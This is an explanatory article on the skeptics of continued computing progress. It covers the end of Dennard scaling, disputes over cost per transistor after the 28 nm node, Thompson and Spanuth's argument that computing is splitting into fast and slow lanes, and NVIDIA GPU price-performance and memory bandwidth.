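# Skeptics of continued computing progress: Dennard scaling, transistor costs and diminishing returns

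## What stopped improving: power after 2005, cost per transistor after 28 nm

A computer chip is a thin piece of silicon covered in transistors, which are switches that a voltage turns on and off. Companies such as Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC print transistors by the billion onto round silicon discs called wafers, then cut each wafer into chips. From the 1960s to the early 2000s, chipmakers shrank the transistor every two or three years. Each time, chips held more transistors and ran faster, and each transistor cost less and drew less power.

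Some researchers, notably Neil Thompson of MIT, argue that this period is over. They say computing still improves, but the gains reach fewer kinds of programs, cost more and are harder to predict. The improvements did not all end at the same time, so judging the argument requires knowing what stopped and when.

Moore's law covers only one of them, the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who soon afterwards co-founded Intel, predicted that this number would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. The industry kept up through a series of process nodes, or generations of manufacturing equipment and methods. The economist Flamm (2018) writes in *Measuring Moore's Law* that each new node cut the smallest printable dimension by about 30 percent, which halves the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5). Nodes have names such as 28 nm (nanometres,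 billionths of a metre) or, at TSMC, N5, N3, N2 and A16. The names no longer match any real dimension and are not comparable between companies. Intel's 10 nm, for example, is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm, as the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) points out.

People who speak of "the end of Moore's law" may be referring to any of four quantities. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon. Power per transistor is the electricity each one draws while working. Cost per transistor is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. Price-performance, which is what buyers usually care about, is computing operations per second per dollar of purchase price. Cost per transistor can stay flat for years while density or price-performance rises, so evidence about one quantity is often poor evidence about another.

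### Power

Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who also invented the main type of computer memory, worked out in the 1970s why smaller transistors did not make chips overheat. A transistor uses most of its power in switching, and the amount is

power = C × f × V²

where C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor takes up per volt), f is how often it switches and V is the supply voltage.

In Dennard scaling, engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and lower its voltage by the same factor. One process node divided every dimension by 1.4, which halved the transistor's area. Its capacitance (C) falls by a factor of 1.4 and its switching frequency (f) can rise by the same factor, so C × f stays the same. If the voltage (V) is also divided by 1.4, V² halves, and so does the power each transistor uses. Twice as many transistors fit in each square millimetre at half the power each, so the chip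 runs faster without running hotter.

If the voltage stays fixed as transistors shrink, each small transistor draws as much power as the large one did. Twice as many fit in the same space, so the power per square millimetre doubles. Holding down the clock speed reduces this increase but does not eliminate it.

| After dividing dimensions by 1.4 | Voltage also falls by 1.4 | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage and clock both fixed |
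|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | halves | halves | halves |
| Power per transistor | halves | unchanged | falls by 1.4 |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | doubles | rises by 1.4 |

The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold, but some current still flows below that threshold. Holt (2016), writing in *Moore's Law* as Intel's head of manufacturing, says that in ordinary transistors at room temperature, this current drops at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 300 to 240 millivolts therefore multiplies the leakage of every idle transistor by ten. Better manufacturing cannot overcome this limit, which comes from the physics of the device.

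Fuller and Hill (2011), presenting the findings of a US National Research Council committee in *The Future of Computing Performance*, put the lowest workable threshold at 200 to 300 millivolts. Fast switching requires a supply voltage at least three times the threshold, so they set the floor for the supply at 0.8 to 0.9 volts. Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) says this became a problem when the layer was less than seven atoms thick. Chip makers largely fixed that leak around 2007 by changing the insulator to a hafnium compound, but the 60-millivolt limit remained. Dennard accepted the new situation early. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) projected the results of further shrinking at a constant supply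 voltage.

Sources date the break anywhere from 2004 to 2007, partly because some go by clock speeds and others by the redesign of the transistor. Clock speeds stalled first, around 2003 and 2004 according to Flamm, when faster chips began to need expensive cooling. He also finds that Intel shipped nothing above 4 GHz until shortly before he wrote in 2018. Intel and its competitors used the extra transistors to put more processors, or cores, on each chip. A program gains from these only if programmers can divide its work into parts that run at the same time, which is one reason ordinary processors improved more slowly afterwards.

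Multicore chips also ran into the power limit, as the right-hand column of the table suggests. With voltage and clock fixed, each shrink still raises the heat per unit of area by about 40 percent, so parts of the chip have to slow down or switch off. Engineers call the idle part "dark silicon". Researchers whom Flamm cites used a model to project that it could reach half the chip by 2018. Flamm also describes desktop computers that were already slowing down or idling cores when a heavy task used all of them.

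Transistor density kept rising despite this. James recounts in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* that new materials and upright, three-dimensional transistors kept Moore's law going after Dennard scaling had ended. Density growth slowed later. Flamm dates the end of the two-year rhythm to 2014, after which Intel took about four years to reach its next node. The gain per node has also shrunk. TSMC quotes N2's density as a little over 1.15 times that of its 3 nm process, whereas a new node once doubled density.

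### The arithmetic of cost

The cost of a transistor depends on what a wafer costs to process and how many good transistors come out of it:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (usable wafer area × transistor density × yield)

Suppose a new node doubles transistor density, the yield (the share of chips that work) stays the same, and the wafer costs 1.4 times as much. Cost per transistor then falls to 1.4 ÷ 2, or 0.7, of what it was, which engineers usually treat as the historical norm for a new node. If the wafer instead costs twice as much, cost per transistor stays the same.

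Figures that Intel gave its shareholders in 2015, and that Flamm read off the chart, show how the 0.7 came about in practice. At each node from 90 nm to 22 nm, area per transistor shrank by 38 percent, less than the ideal 50, because wiring took up more of the room. Processing a given area of wafer became 9 to 18 percent dearer. Cost per transistor still fell by a quarter to a third each time. (Flamm finds the constant 38 percent puzzling, and suspects a trend line where one would expect measured averages.)

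Wafers had stayed affordable for so long partly because they kept getting bigger. Each node raised the cost of processing a unit of area, but every so often the industry moved to a larger wafer, which cut that cost sharply. The last such move, to wafers 300 mm across, came around 2002. Intel had expected to use 450 mm wafers at its 22 nm node, but it moved to that node in 2012 without them, and TSMC still makes its newest chips on 300 mm wafers.

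### The claim about 28 nm

The best-known statement that the saving has disappeared comes from Zvi Or-Bach, chief executive of a company called MonolithIC 3D. In March 2014 Or-Bach (2014) argued that 28 nm was the last node of Moore's law. Manufacturers would go on packing more transistors onto a chip, he wrote, but no longer at a lower cost each, and many chips would become dearer if their designers moved them to a newer node. (He reads Moore's 1965 article as a claim about the cheapest way to make a component. By the usual definition, a count of transistors, Moore's law would have carried on.)

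The first of the two parts of his case is that wafers were getting more expensive, mainly because of lithography, the step that prints the pattern with light. Below about 28 nm, existing machines could no longer print the finest layers in one exposure, so manufacturers had to split a layer into two patterns and print them one after the other. Or-Bach's follow-up, *Paradigm Shift in Semiconductor Industry* (2014), reproduces a chart by GlobalFoundries, a contract chip maker, that shows the added cost.

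The other part is that much of a chip's area holds SRAM, the fast memory beside the processor, which shrinks badly. According to figures Or-Bach took from industry presentations, logic circuits could in principle become about 4 times denser between 28 nm and 16/14 nm, but SRAM only about 1.1 times, and SRAM took up more than 65 percent of an average phone-type chip. Another 10 percent or so went to input-output and analog circuits, which hardly shrink. A chip with those proportions would still need about 75 percent of its old area after the move (65 ÷ 1.1, plus 10, plus 25 ÷ 4), so a wafer that costs a third more would cancel the saving.

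Or-Bach has an interest in the conclusion because his company works on stacking layers of transistors, which his article recommends as the alternative to further shrinking. Still, the charts he relied on came from GlobalFoundries, Nvidia, the equipment maker ASML and independent analysts, and others were worried at the same time. In 2013 the consultancy McKinsey warned that reductions in cost per transistor could flatten below 28 nm. Flamm lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among the chip designers that complained publicly. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation for their graphics chips and stayed on 28 nm for five years. Even at Samsung, which sells chip manufacturing, the director of foundry marketing said plainly in 2015 that "the cost per transistor has increased" at 14 nm and would go on rising.

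The claim resurfaced in December 2023, when Milind Shah of Google taught part of a short course at IEDM, a leading conference on transistor technology. He wrote on one slide that the 0.7-fold cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes a chart in which the cost of 100 million gates (small logic circuits), set to one at 28 nm, stays level or rises at later nodes. Google designs its own chips and buys many wafers, so the slide is better evidence than a blog post by someone promoting an alternative to shrinking transistors. However, it is teaching material with no published method, and it reached the press through an article by Or-Bach himself.

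In that article, Or-Bach dates the end of SRAM shrinking to the 5 nm node, several generations after 28 nm, which counts against the 2014 version. If memory cells kept shrinking until then, his earlier figure of 1.1 was too pessimistic as a general forecast, though he had limited it to memory with decent performance. He was right about wafer costs. Chipmakers replaced much of the double printing with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and Tom's Hardware puts the price of one machine at about $200 million and that of a leading-edge factory at $20 billion to $30 billion.

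### Estimates that disagree

Intel denied at the time that anything had stalled. Holt conceded that wafer costs were rising faster than before, but argued that Intel had increased density even faster, keeping cost per transistor on its historical trend through 14 nm. Intel's own numbers make this hard to accept at face value. A 2012 slide for shareholders showed a transistor at 22 nm costing about 11 percent as much as one at 90 nm, but the corresponding slide in 2015 showed 26 percent. The change made the older savings look smaller and the latest ones look like an acceleration. Flamm thinks Intel had probably stopped counting transistors on real chips and begun to use a theoretical density, which ignores the extra space needed for wiring.

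Flamm also suggests how Intel and its competitors' customers could both have been right about their own costs. Printing a chip requires a set of masks, the stencils for its layers, and the set costs the same however many wafers the designer orders. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. The 14 nm set adds $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer if spread over 5,000 wafers, but $20,000 to $36,000 if spread over 500, which is several times the cost of processing the wafer. Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year from a few designs, so masks added little to the cost of each. For a small firm, the older node could be cheaper per transistor even where the newer one was cheaper to run.

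The research firm SemiAnalysis takes roughly this position. Its article *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* says that cost per transistor kept falling at 5 nm and even 3 nm, but only for customers with large wafer volumes. It adds that widely quoted estimates of design costs are far too high, since start-ups had brought out 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software.

The most useful public numbers come from a 2020 model of TSMC's prices by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The table appears in TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. A wafer cost $3,984 at 16/12 nm, $5,992 at 10 nm, $9,346 at 7 nm and $16,988 at 5 nm. Over the same nodes, the price per chip fell from $331 to $274 to $233, then rose to $238. Dividing wafer price by chip price gives 12 chips per wafer at 16/12 nm and 71 at 5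 nm, so CSET must have held the number of transistors per chip constant and let the chip shrink. On that reading, the price per transistor fell by 28 percent over three nodes. It would have fallen by 66 percent if each node had multiplied it by 0.7.

In CSET's model, cost per transistor fell further after 28 nm, but the skeptics are right that it fell more slowly than before. The model may overstate the cost at 5 nm. Jones, who sells detailed cost models to the industry, judged in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that CSET's prices were too low for old nodes and too high for the newest.

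His main complaint was that CSET mishandled the difference between what a wafer costs TSMC and what TSMC charges for it. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, which adds to the cost of every wafer while a node is new. Once the write-off ends, the cost of making a wafer drops by more than half. TSMC keeps much of the difference as profit, so its margins are low on new nodes and high on old ones. A foundry's cost per transistor can therefore fall while its customers pay the same per transistor. Shah's line could in principle show either the foundry's cost or the customers' price, and it is unclear which from the slide's published description.

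Memory chip prices provide a check that doesn't require a cost model, because they are public and many buyers treat the chips as interchangeable. Flamm finds that, outside a decade of trade disputes that began in 1985, these prices had fallen by more than 20 to 30 percent a year, but from 2011 to 2016 they generally fell at half that rate or less. This supporting evidence is weaker because three companies made most of the world's DRAM by then, and prices in such a market can stay high for reasons unrelated to manufacturing.

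### Wafer prices at the newest nodes

Whether TSMC's N2, which went into production in late 2025, raised the price per transistor depends on the wafer price, which TSMC does not publish. EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* (2025) put a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and an N2 wafer at $30,000 or more. With 1.15 times the density and equal yield, those prices make each N2 transistor about 30 percent more expensive. A week later, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relayed a report that the increase was only 10–20 percent, which would leave the price per transistor within about 4 percent of its 3 nm level.

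Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, had already doubted the higher figure. His firm worked out from TSMC's accounts that 3 nm wafers sold in volume for thousands of dollars less than $20,000, and estimated N2 at under $30,000. He thought a price of $30,000 would push customers towards Intel and Samsung. His estimates deserve more weight because they rest on accounts rather than market rumour. They are consistent with anything from a flat price per transistor to a marked rise. None of the three sources suggests a return to 0.7.

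EE Times called N2 the first major node at which cost per transistor would rise. That is hard to reconcile with Samsung's 2015 statement and Shah's chart, so sources disagree on when the trend reversed. The increases also have causes other than physics. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, where chips cost 5 to 20 percent more than in Taiwan, according to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. TSMC also had about 70 percent of all foundry revenue in mid-2025, and a seller with that share can raise prices even when its costs stay the same.

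The starkest estimate comes from Bajarin (2026) of the consultancy Creative Strategies. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, he models a large AI chip and estimates about $5.40 per billion transistors at N5 and about $11 at A16, the node after N2. By his account, the cost per transistor had been nearly flat for years before N2. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin says the A16 figure could be anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in its exact level. His inputs include wafer prices, so the $11 presumably includes TSMC's profit as well as its costs.

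Wafer prices allow a rough check of Bajarin's doubling. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* relays a rumour about what appears to be A16. That price is 2.6 times CSET's $16,988 for N5, so the doubling would follow if the number of good transistors per wafer rose by only about 30 percent between the two nodes. Such a small rise is conceivable for very large chips, which lose a lot of output to defects. But one of those prices is a rumour and Jones thinks the other is too high, so the doubling is best treated as a pessimistic estimate.

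### From transistors to computing per dollar

Price-performance is the number of transistors a dollar buys multiplied by the operations per second each transistor contributes. For decades, manufacturing improvements raised the first by increasing density and the second by increasing clock speed. If a dollar now buys a fixed number of transistors, doubling the transistors on a chip also doubles its silicon cost. A chip that is faster only because it has more transistors would then offer no more computing per dollar than its predecessor.

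Designers can still get more operations from each transistor by removing circuits that a task does not need or by using fewer bits for each number. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and its 2022 successor cost $34,000, yet the research group Epoch AI calculates that the newer chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Shah's line is flat throughout those years. The purchase price also covers memory, packaging and the designer's margin, any of which can change even when the cost per transistor does not.

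Newer nodes also still reduce power use, which neither cost per transistor nor price-performance measures. TSMC says that N2 uses 30 percent less power than the previous node. For an owner who runs chips day and night, the savings on electricity can justify moving to transistors that are no cheaper to buy.

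## Thompson and Spanuth: why computing would split into fast and slow lanes

Rising transistor costs affect everyone who buys computers, but some buyers can compensate by using chips designed for their kind of work. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue that this will divide computing into a fast lane and a slow lane. Programs in the fast lane, such as those that train AI models, move to specialized processors and become many times faster. The rest stay on general-purpose processors, mainly CPUs, which improve less and less.

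Economists call a widely usable technology "general purpose" when its improvement and its market growth drive each other. CPUs fit this description for decades. Better CPUs attracted more users, whose purchases paid for the next improvement. The market grew from a few military and space programs to the owners of more than two billion PCs, and Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories in ten years.

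Thompson and Spanuth say the cycle also runs in reverse. When CPUs improve slowly, owners replace them less often. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were keeping PCs for five to six years, up from four. Users with heavy workloads switch to specialized chips. Both changes leave less money for the next generation of CPUs, which then improves even more slowly.

In a longer working paper of the same name, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) compare CPUs with electric motors. Around 1918 the Hamilton-Beach company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive a sewing machine and other household appliances. If these motors had improved as fast as CPUs later did, one cheap model might have powered everything in the house. They improved more slowly, and every appliance now has its own motor.

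The argument holds only if CPU improvement has slowed, the slowdown makes specialized chips worth buying, and new process nodes have become harder to finance.

### How much CPUs slowed

Thompson and Spanuth measure the slowdown with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index for processors, which is meant to adjust for changes in quality. They report that performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 2000–2004, 29 percent in 2004–2008 and 8 percent in 2008–2013. Over ten years, performance per dollar would grow 50-fold at 48 percent a year but only double at 8 percent.

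These percentages are actually the rates at which prices fell. If a price falls by 48 percent, 52 cents buys what a dollar used to buy, so a dollar buys 92 percent more. At that pace, the ten-year gain would be nearly 700-fold. An 8 percent fall is a gain of about 9 percent, so the second figure hardly changes. Thompson and Spanuth therefore understated the slowdown shown in their source.

A more serious problem is that the index itself may be wrong. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that it missed most of the price decline after the early 2000s. The Bureau tracked the price of each chip model over time, which worked while Intel cut the prices of old models whenever it released better ones. Intel cut the price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year. By 2010–2012 it was doing so for only about a fifth of them. If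 a better chip is released at the old chip's price and the old chip's price doesn't fall, buyers get more for their money but the index doesn't change.

Byrne and his colleagues instead ran a regression of chip prices on speed, using each model's prices from its first year on sale and measuring speed with SPEC's standard test programs. By their estimate, the price of a given level of performance fell by 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by 6 percent a year. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers the same years as Thompson and Spanuth's last figure, they estimated a 43 percent annual fall, compared with 8 percent in the official index. If they are right, improvement in CPU performance per dollar hardly slowed, and the first premise is false.

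Sawyer and So (2018) gave the Bureau's reply in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*. They reproduced the result, a decline of 45 percent a year, and then varied the measure of quality. The SPEC score behind that result measures speed on one task at a time, so extra cores barely raise it. Three Intel chips with two, four and eight cores scored 73, 71 and 72, yet they sold for $117, $339 and $999. When Sawyer and So used the SPEC score for many simultaneous tasks, the annual decline shrank to 30 percent, although Byrne and colleagues had reported very similar results with either score. With nine measures of quality in the regression, the decline was 9 percent. Sawyer and So then tried all 512 combinations of the nine, which gave an average decline of 14 percent. None produced a decline as steep as the one based on the single-task score alone.

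Flamm also thinks the 42 percent comes from leaving out variables that affect price. He simulated a market in which quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, and a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75. This shows that the bias can be large, though he chose the simulation's numbers. Flamm's own index, built from detailed chip features, shows price declines slowing sharply, but it could understate those declines because his regression gives each chip design its own constant. When Intel introduced a better-value design and left its old prices alone, that constant would have absorbed much of the gain and kept it out of the index.

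A simpler check is how much Intel's chips improved at a given price. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, report that the average score of Intel's $200–$299 processors on PassMark, another speed test, rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. That is about 11.5 percent a year, and chips at $300–$399 improved at almost the same rate. A price decline of 42 percent a year would mean that a dollar bought almost nine times as much performance in 2013 as in 2009. Such a gain is hard to reconcile with chips at a fixed price taking nearly eleven years to improve a little over threefold.

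So Byrne and colleagues were right that the official method had stopped working, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since adopted its own regression for desktop processors. But Byrne and colleagues' estimate is probably much too high. The evidence seems to fit best with an improvement of about 10 to 15 percent a year. That is three- or fourfold over a decade, compared with Thompson and Spanuth's twofold, and both are far below 50-fold. Programs that use only one core will have gained less than the PassMark figures suggest.

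### When a specialized chip pays off

A specialized processor is faster at a particular kind of work but costs more, because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. Thompson and Spanuth imagine a user who can spend the same sum on one specialized chip or on a series of CPUs, each better than the last. The specialized chip stays equally fast for T years, while the CPUs start slower and catch up. The user should choose the specialized chip if it does more work in total over the T years, which is the case when

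Pₛ / Pᵤ ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

Here Pₛ is the performance of the specialized chip, Pᵤ is the performance of the first CPU, and r is the natural logarithm of one plus the CPU's annual improvement rate. The right-hand side is the average performance of the CPUs over the period, as a multiple of Pᵤ.

Suppose T is five years. If CPUs improve by 48 percent a year, r is 0.392 and the right-hand side comes to 3.1, so the specialized chip has to start out at least 3.1 times faster. If CPUs improve by 8 percent a year, r is 0.077 and a chip that starts out 1.2 times faster is enough. Chips that would have been a waste of money in 2002 became worth designing because CPUs were improving more slowly.

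T depends on how many specialized chips the designer makes. In the working paper, Thompson and Spanuth assume that any chip costs $50 to manufacture, that a CPU has another $50 of fixed costs, that users replace CPUs every four years, and that designing a specialized chip costs $30 million. If a company makes 400,000 specialized chips, the design adds $75 to the cost of each, for a total of $125. The same money would buy one and a quarter CPUs, or five years' worth. If the company makes fewer chips, each one costs more and is compared with a longer series of CPUs.

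They use these assumptions to calculate how many chips a designer has to make before specialization becomes worthwhile. The table adds the value of T that each volume implies.

| Speedup over a CPU | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Implied T | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year | Implied T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 16 years | 15,000 | 82 years |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 46 years |
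| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 17 years |

The model's most quoted result is the drop in break-even volume from 83,000 to 15,000 chips, or from a million to 81,000, but it implies absurdly long periods of use. At 15,000 chips, each chip's share of the design costs is $2,000 and it sells for the price of about twenty CPUs, so the calculation compares it with twenty CPUs used one after another for 82 years. A real buyer might instead run the twenty CPUs side by side for four years, in which case a specialized chip that is 100 times faster would easily outperform them, however quickly CPUs improve. The model is right that slower CPU progress favors specialized chips that stay in use for several years, but its break-even volumes shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

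The volumes also depend on the assumed design cost of $30 million, which is for an older node. A leading-edge design cost about $80 million in 2018, and using that figure raises every volume by a factor of 2.7. Users must also pay to adapt their software. At an assumed $11 per line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines for a new chip costs about $1 million, and rewriting the roughly 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. This expense keeps some users on CPUs, but it also keeps those who have left from coming back.

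Few programs run 100 times faster on specialized chips. Large gains are possible if a program can do many calculations at once, in a predictable order, with little data fetching and low precision. Nvidia's own comparisons of its 2016 graphics processor (GPU) with CPUs showed speedups of 5 to 34 times for scientific and engineering programs, and more than 35 times for a neural network. Researchers at Intel, which sells CPUs, objected that such comparisons use poorly tuned CPU software, but they still found a GPU 2.5 times faster after tuning the CPU software. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, even a speedup that small is enough to justify a specialized chip if CPUs are improving slowly and the market is large.

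Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would have moved to specialized chips even if CPUs had kept improving at their old rate. Its speedup and market are large enough to justify the cost. The CPU slowdown matters more for users with smaller speedups or markets, who would have stayed on CPUs if those had kept improving. Specialized chips are their second choice, so their switching doesn't show that computing is advancing as it used to.

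### Who pays for the next factory

The remaining premise concerns the cost of new process nodes. In 2017 a factory for the next node cost about $7 billion. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that fixed costs, including process development, grew 13 percent a year, while the chip market grew only 5 percent. Companies dropped out as a result. Twenty-five had leading-edge factories in 2002–2003, but by 2014–2016 only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries remained, and GlobalFoundries then announced it would not develop the next node.

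The surviving manufacturers could keep up with rising costs because they took over the market share of those that left. If all manufacturers had been the same size, each one's share would have grown from 4 to 25 percent, or by 14 percent a year. That growth and the market's own 5 percent growth together more than cover cost growth of 13 percent. With three companies left, this source of growth has nearly run out.

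Thompson and Spanuth projected the trend forward and found that the leading edge would support only one manufacturer in 2026 if the market stopped growing, or in 2032 if it grew by 5 percent a year. That manufacturer's yearly fixed costs would equal the revenue of the whole leading-edge market. The two researchers used this projection to argue that the trend could not continue and that manufacturers would therefore have to bring out new nodes much less often.

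Both dates are when costs would have tripled relative to revenue since 2017, which makes sense if the market had room for about three manufacturers that year. The projection is very sensitive to revenue growth. If revenue grew 10 percent a year, costs would take about 40 years to triple relative to it, and at 13 percent they never would.

By late 2026, TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all still making leading-edge chips, though Intel has had help from the US government, which became a shareholder in 2025. But TSMC now dominates the foundry business. Costs have risen at least as fast as Thompson and Spanuth assumed. Leading-edge factories are now quoted at $20 billion to $30 billion each, three to four times the 2017 figure, although newer factories may also be larger.

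New nodes have kept coming faster than Thompson and Spanuth expected. They cited a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 5 nm chips would be in large-scale production by 2026, and many of the people they interviewed doubted that shrinking transistors beyond 7 nm would be worthwhile. TSMC reached large-scale production of 5 nm chips in 2020. It followed with 3 nm in late 2022 and N2 in late 2025, so the interval between nodes has grown from two years to between two and a half and three. Progress has slowed, especially as each node now brings a smaller gain in density, but less than they predicted.

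Thompson and Spanuth mainly underestimated how much AI companies would pay. In 2018 they expected specialized chips to draw money away from new nodes, because a chip made in small numbers is often cheapest on an old node and its owner replaces it less often. But Nvidia, Google and others order AI chips in huge numbers, replace them quickly and have TSMC make them on advanced nodes, usually one behind the newest phone chips. TSMC still finds buyers for its latest wafers despite their price. Thompson and Spanuth had themselves written that the last benefits of shrinking would "come at a price premium" that companies would pay only for important commercial applications, and AI is one of those applications.

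This weakens the link between specialization and slower CPUs. TSMC makes AMD's CPUs in the same factories as Nvidia's AI chips, so spending on AI also pays for nodes that CPU designers can use. CPU buyers gain less from this than they did in the old cycle, because wafers are expensive and each transistor is no cheaper than before. If AI spending fell sharply, TSMC would still have to cover the cost of its factories, and the projection's arithmetic would apply again.

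### Who is left in the slow lane

Thompson and Spanuth expect programs to stay on CPUs for one of three reasons: the work doesn't suit a specialized chip, too few people need one, or the people who need one can't coordinate to pay for its design.

Thompson and Spanuth use databases that record transactions as their example of unsuitable work. Demand is high, since every bank and card company runs them, but requests arrive unpredictably and handling them in parallel is risky. If an account holds $125 and two withdrawals of $100 arrive together, a computer that checked both at the same moment would approve both.

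Climate modeling is an example of a field with too little demand for specialized chips. Purpose-built hardware could in theory run more precise models, but the community is small and in 2018 ran most of its calculations on ordinary commercial machines. Fields whose methods change quickly have a similar problem, because a chip designed for this year's method may be useless before it has paid for itself.

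Cloud companies can solve the problem of organizing buyers. Google's TPU, a chip for neural networks, began as an in-house project. In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need to double its data centers. It designed the TPU in 15 months, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars, and later began renting it out. A small company that can't afford to develop its own chip can now rent one by the hour, as long as its program resembles one that Google or Amazon already needed a chip for.

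The cloud companies have also started designing CPUs. Amazon has rented out its Graviton processors since 2018, and Microsoft and Google have followed with their own. These run databases and other ordinary software, so people in the slow lane benefit directly. A company that rents out computers can fund a CPU design from the money it saves by using its own chips, without selling any, which is a source of funding Thompson and Spanuth left out. But part of the gain comes from cutting out Intel's profit margin, which a company can do only once.

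Neither kind of chip helps a scientist much if their calculations are unlike anyone else's. Many such users have moved to GPUs, the closest they can get to the fast lane, but AI companies use the same chips and have little need for the high-precision arithmetic that much of science requires.

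## AI chips as the test: what a dollar buys

If any hardware has escaped the slowdown, it should be the chips that train and run AI models, since AI is the busiest part of Thompson and Spanuth's fast lane. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, including Thompson and Flamm, checked this in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). They gathered the specifications of 102 datacenter GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025, then fit a constant yearly growth rate to each specification and to each specification divided by the chip's launch price. The last column of the table compounds the per-dollar rates over ten years.

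| | Growth per year | Growth per dollar per year | Gain per dollar over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62.3% | 40.8% | 31-fold |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51.4% | 31.3% | 15-fold |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 9.0% | 2.4-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 7.8% | 2.1-fold |

The number of bits is the length of each number the chip calculates with. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and they are good enough for most AI work. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory.

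Arithmetic on these GPUs has become cheaper about three times as fast as CPUs have, for which a rate of 10 to 15 percent a year seems right. Memory has not become cheaper as quickly as CPUs. Launch prices for the GPUs themselves rose by 14.8 percent a year.

The data have some weaknesses. The speeds are theoretical peaks at a clock rate the chip can hold only briefly. NVIDIA rarely publishes a list price for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the GPUs from the per-dollar figures. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation, which makes every per-dollar rate a few percentage points too low but does not affect the gap between arithmetic and memory.

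### Waiting for memory

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. To produce each word of an answer, a chip running a language model has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does one operation per byte. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second but fetch only 2 trillion bytes, according to slides for an ACM talk. It could do 156 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When it serves a single user, more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

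Companies get around this by batching, which means answering many users at once so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. Training also handles many words together, so it is less affected. But batching doesn't help with the data the chip stores about each conversation, which it has to read separately for every user. Batching also makes very fast replies hard to provide. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that OpenAI and other labs are considering chips from Cerebras and Groq for work such as live voice conversation, where a user notices any delay.

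The imbalance used to be much smaller. The P100 of 2016 could do about 29 operations per byte fetched, a fifth as many as the A100. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit arithmetic per unit of bandwidth grew by 32.5 percent a year over the whole period they studied. A new chip's extra arithmetic is worth its full price only to buyers whose programs can do more and more operations per byte.

The engineer jianyuh (2026), in *token economics*, disputes that the gap is widening. Shorter numbers take up fewer bytes, so the same bandwidth delivers more of them. After allowing for this, jianyuh argues, arithmetic and bandwidth have grown in step from the A100 to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and a chip from any of these generations can do about 300 multiplications in the time one number takes to arrive. The published specifications don't support this over the whole range. The A100's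 work out to 156 multiplications per number. For Rubin, SemiAnalysis gives 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which with jianyuh's own bandwidth figure of 20 trillion bytes a second works out to 625. The ratio has quadrupled, though jianyuh is right that shorter numbers make the gap smaller than it would otherwise be.

### Scientific computing

Many scientific programs need 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. The 64-bit performance of NVIDIA's fastest chip of each year grew by 41.2 percent a year, but it peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen. The Blackwell Ultra B300 of 2025 has so few 64-bit units that Del Sozzo and colleagues leave it off their 64-bit trend line.

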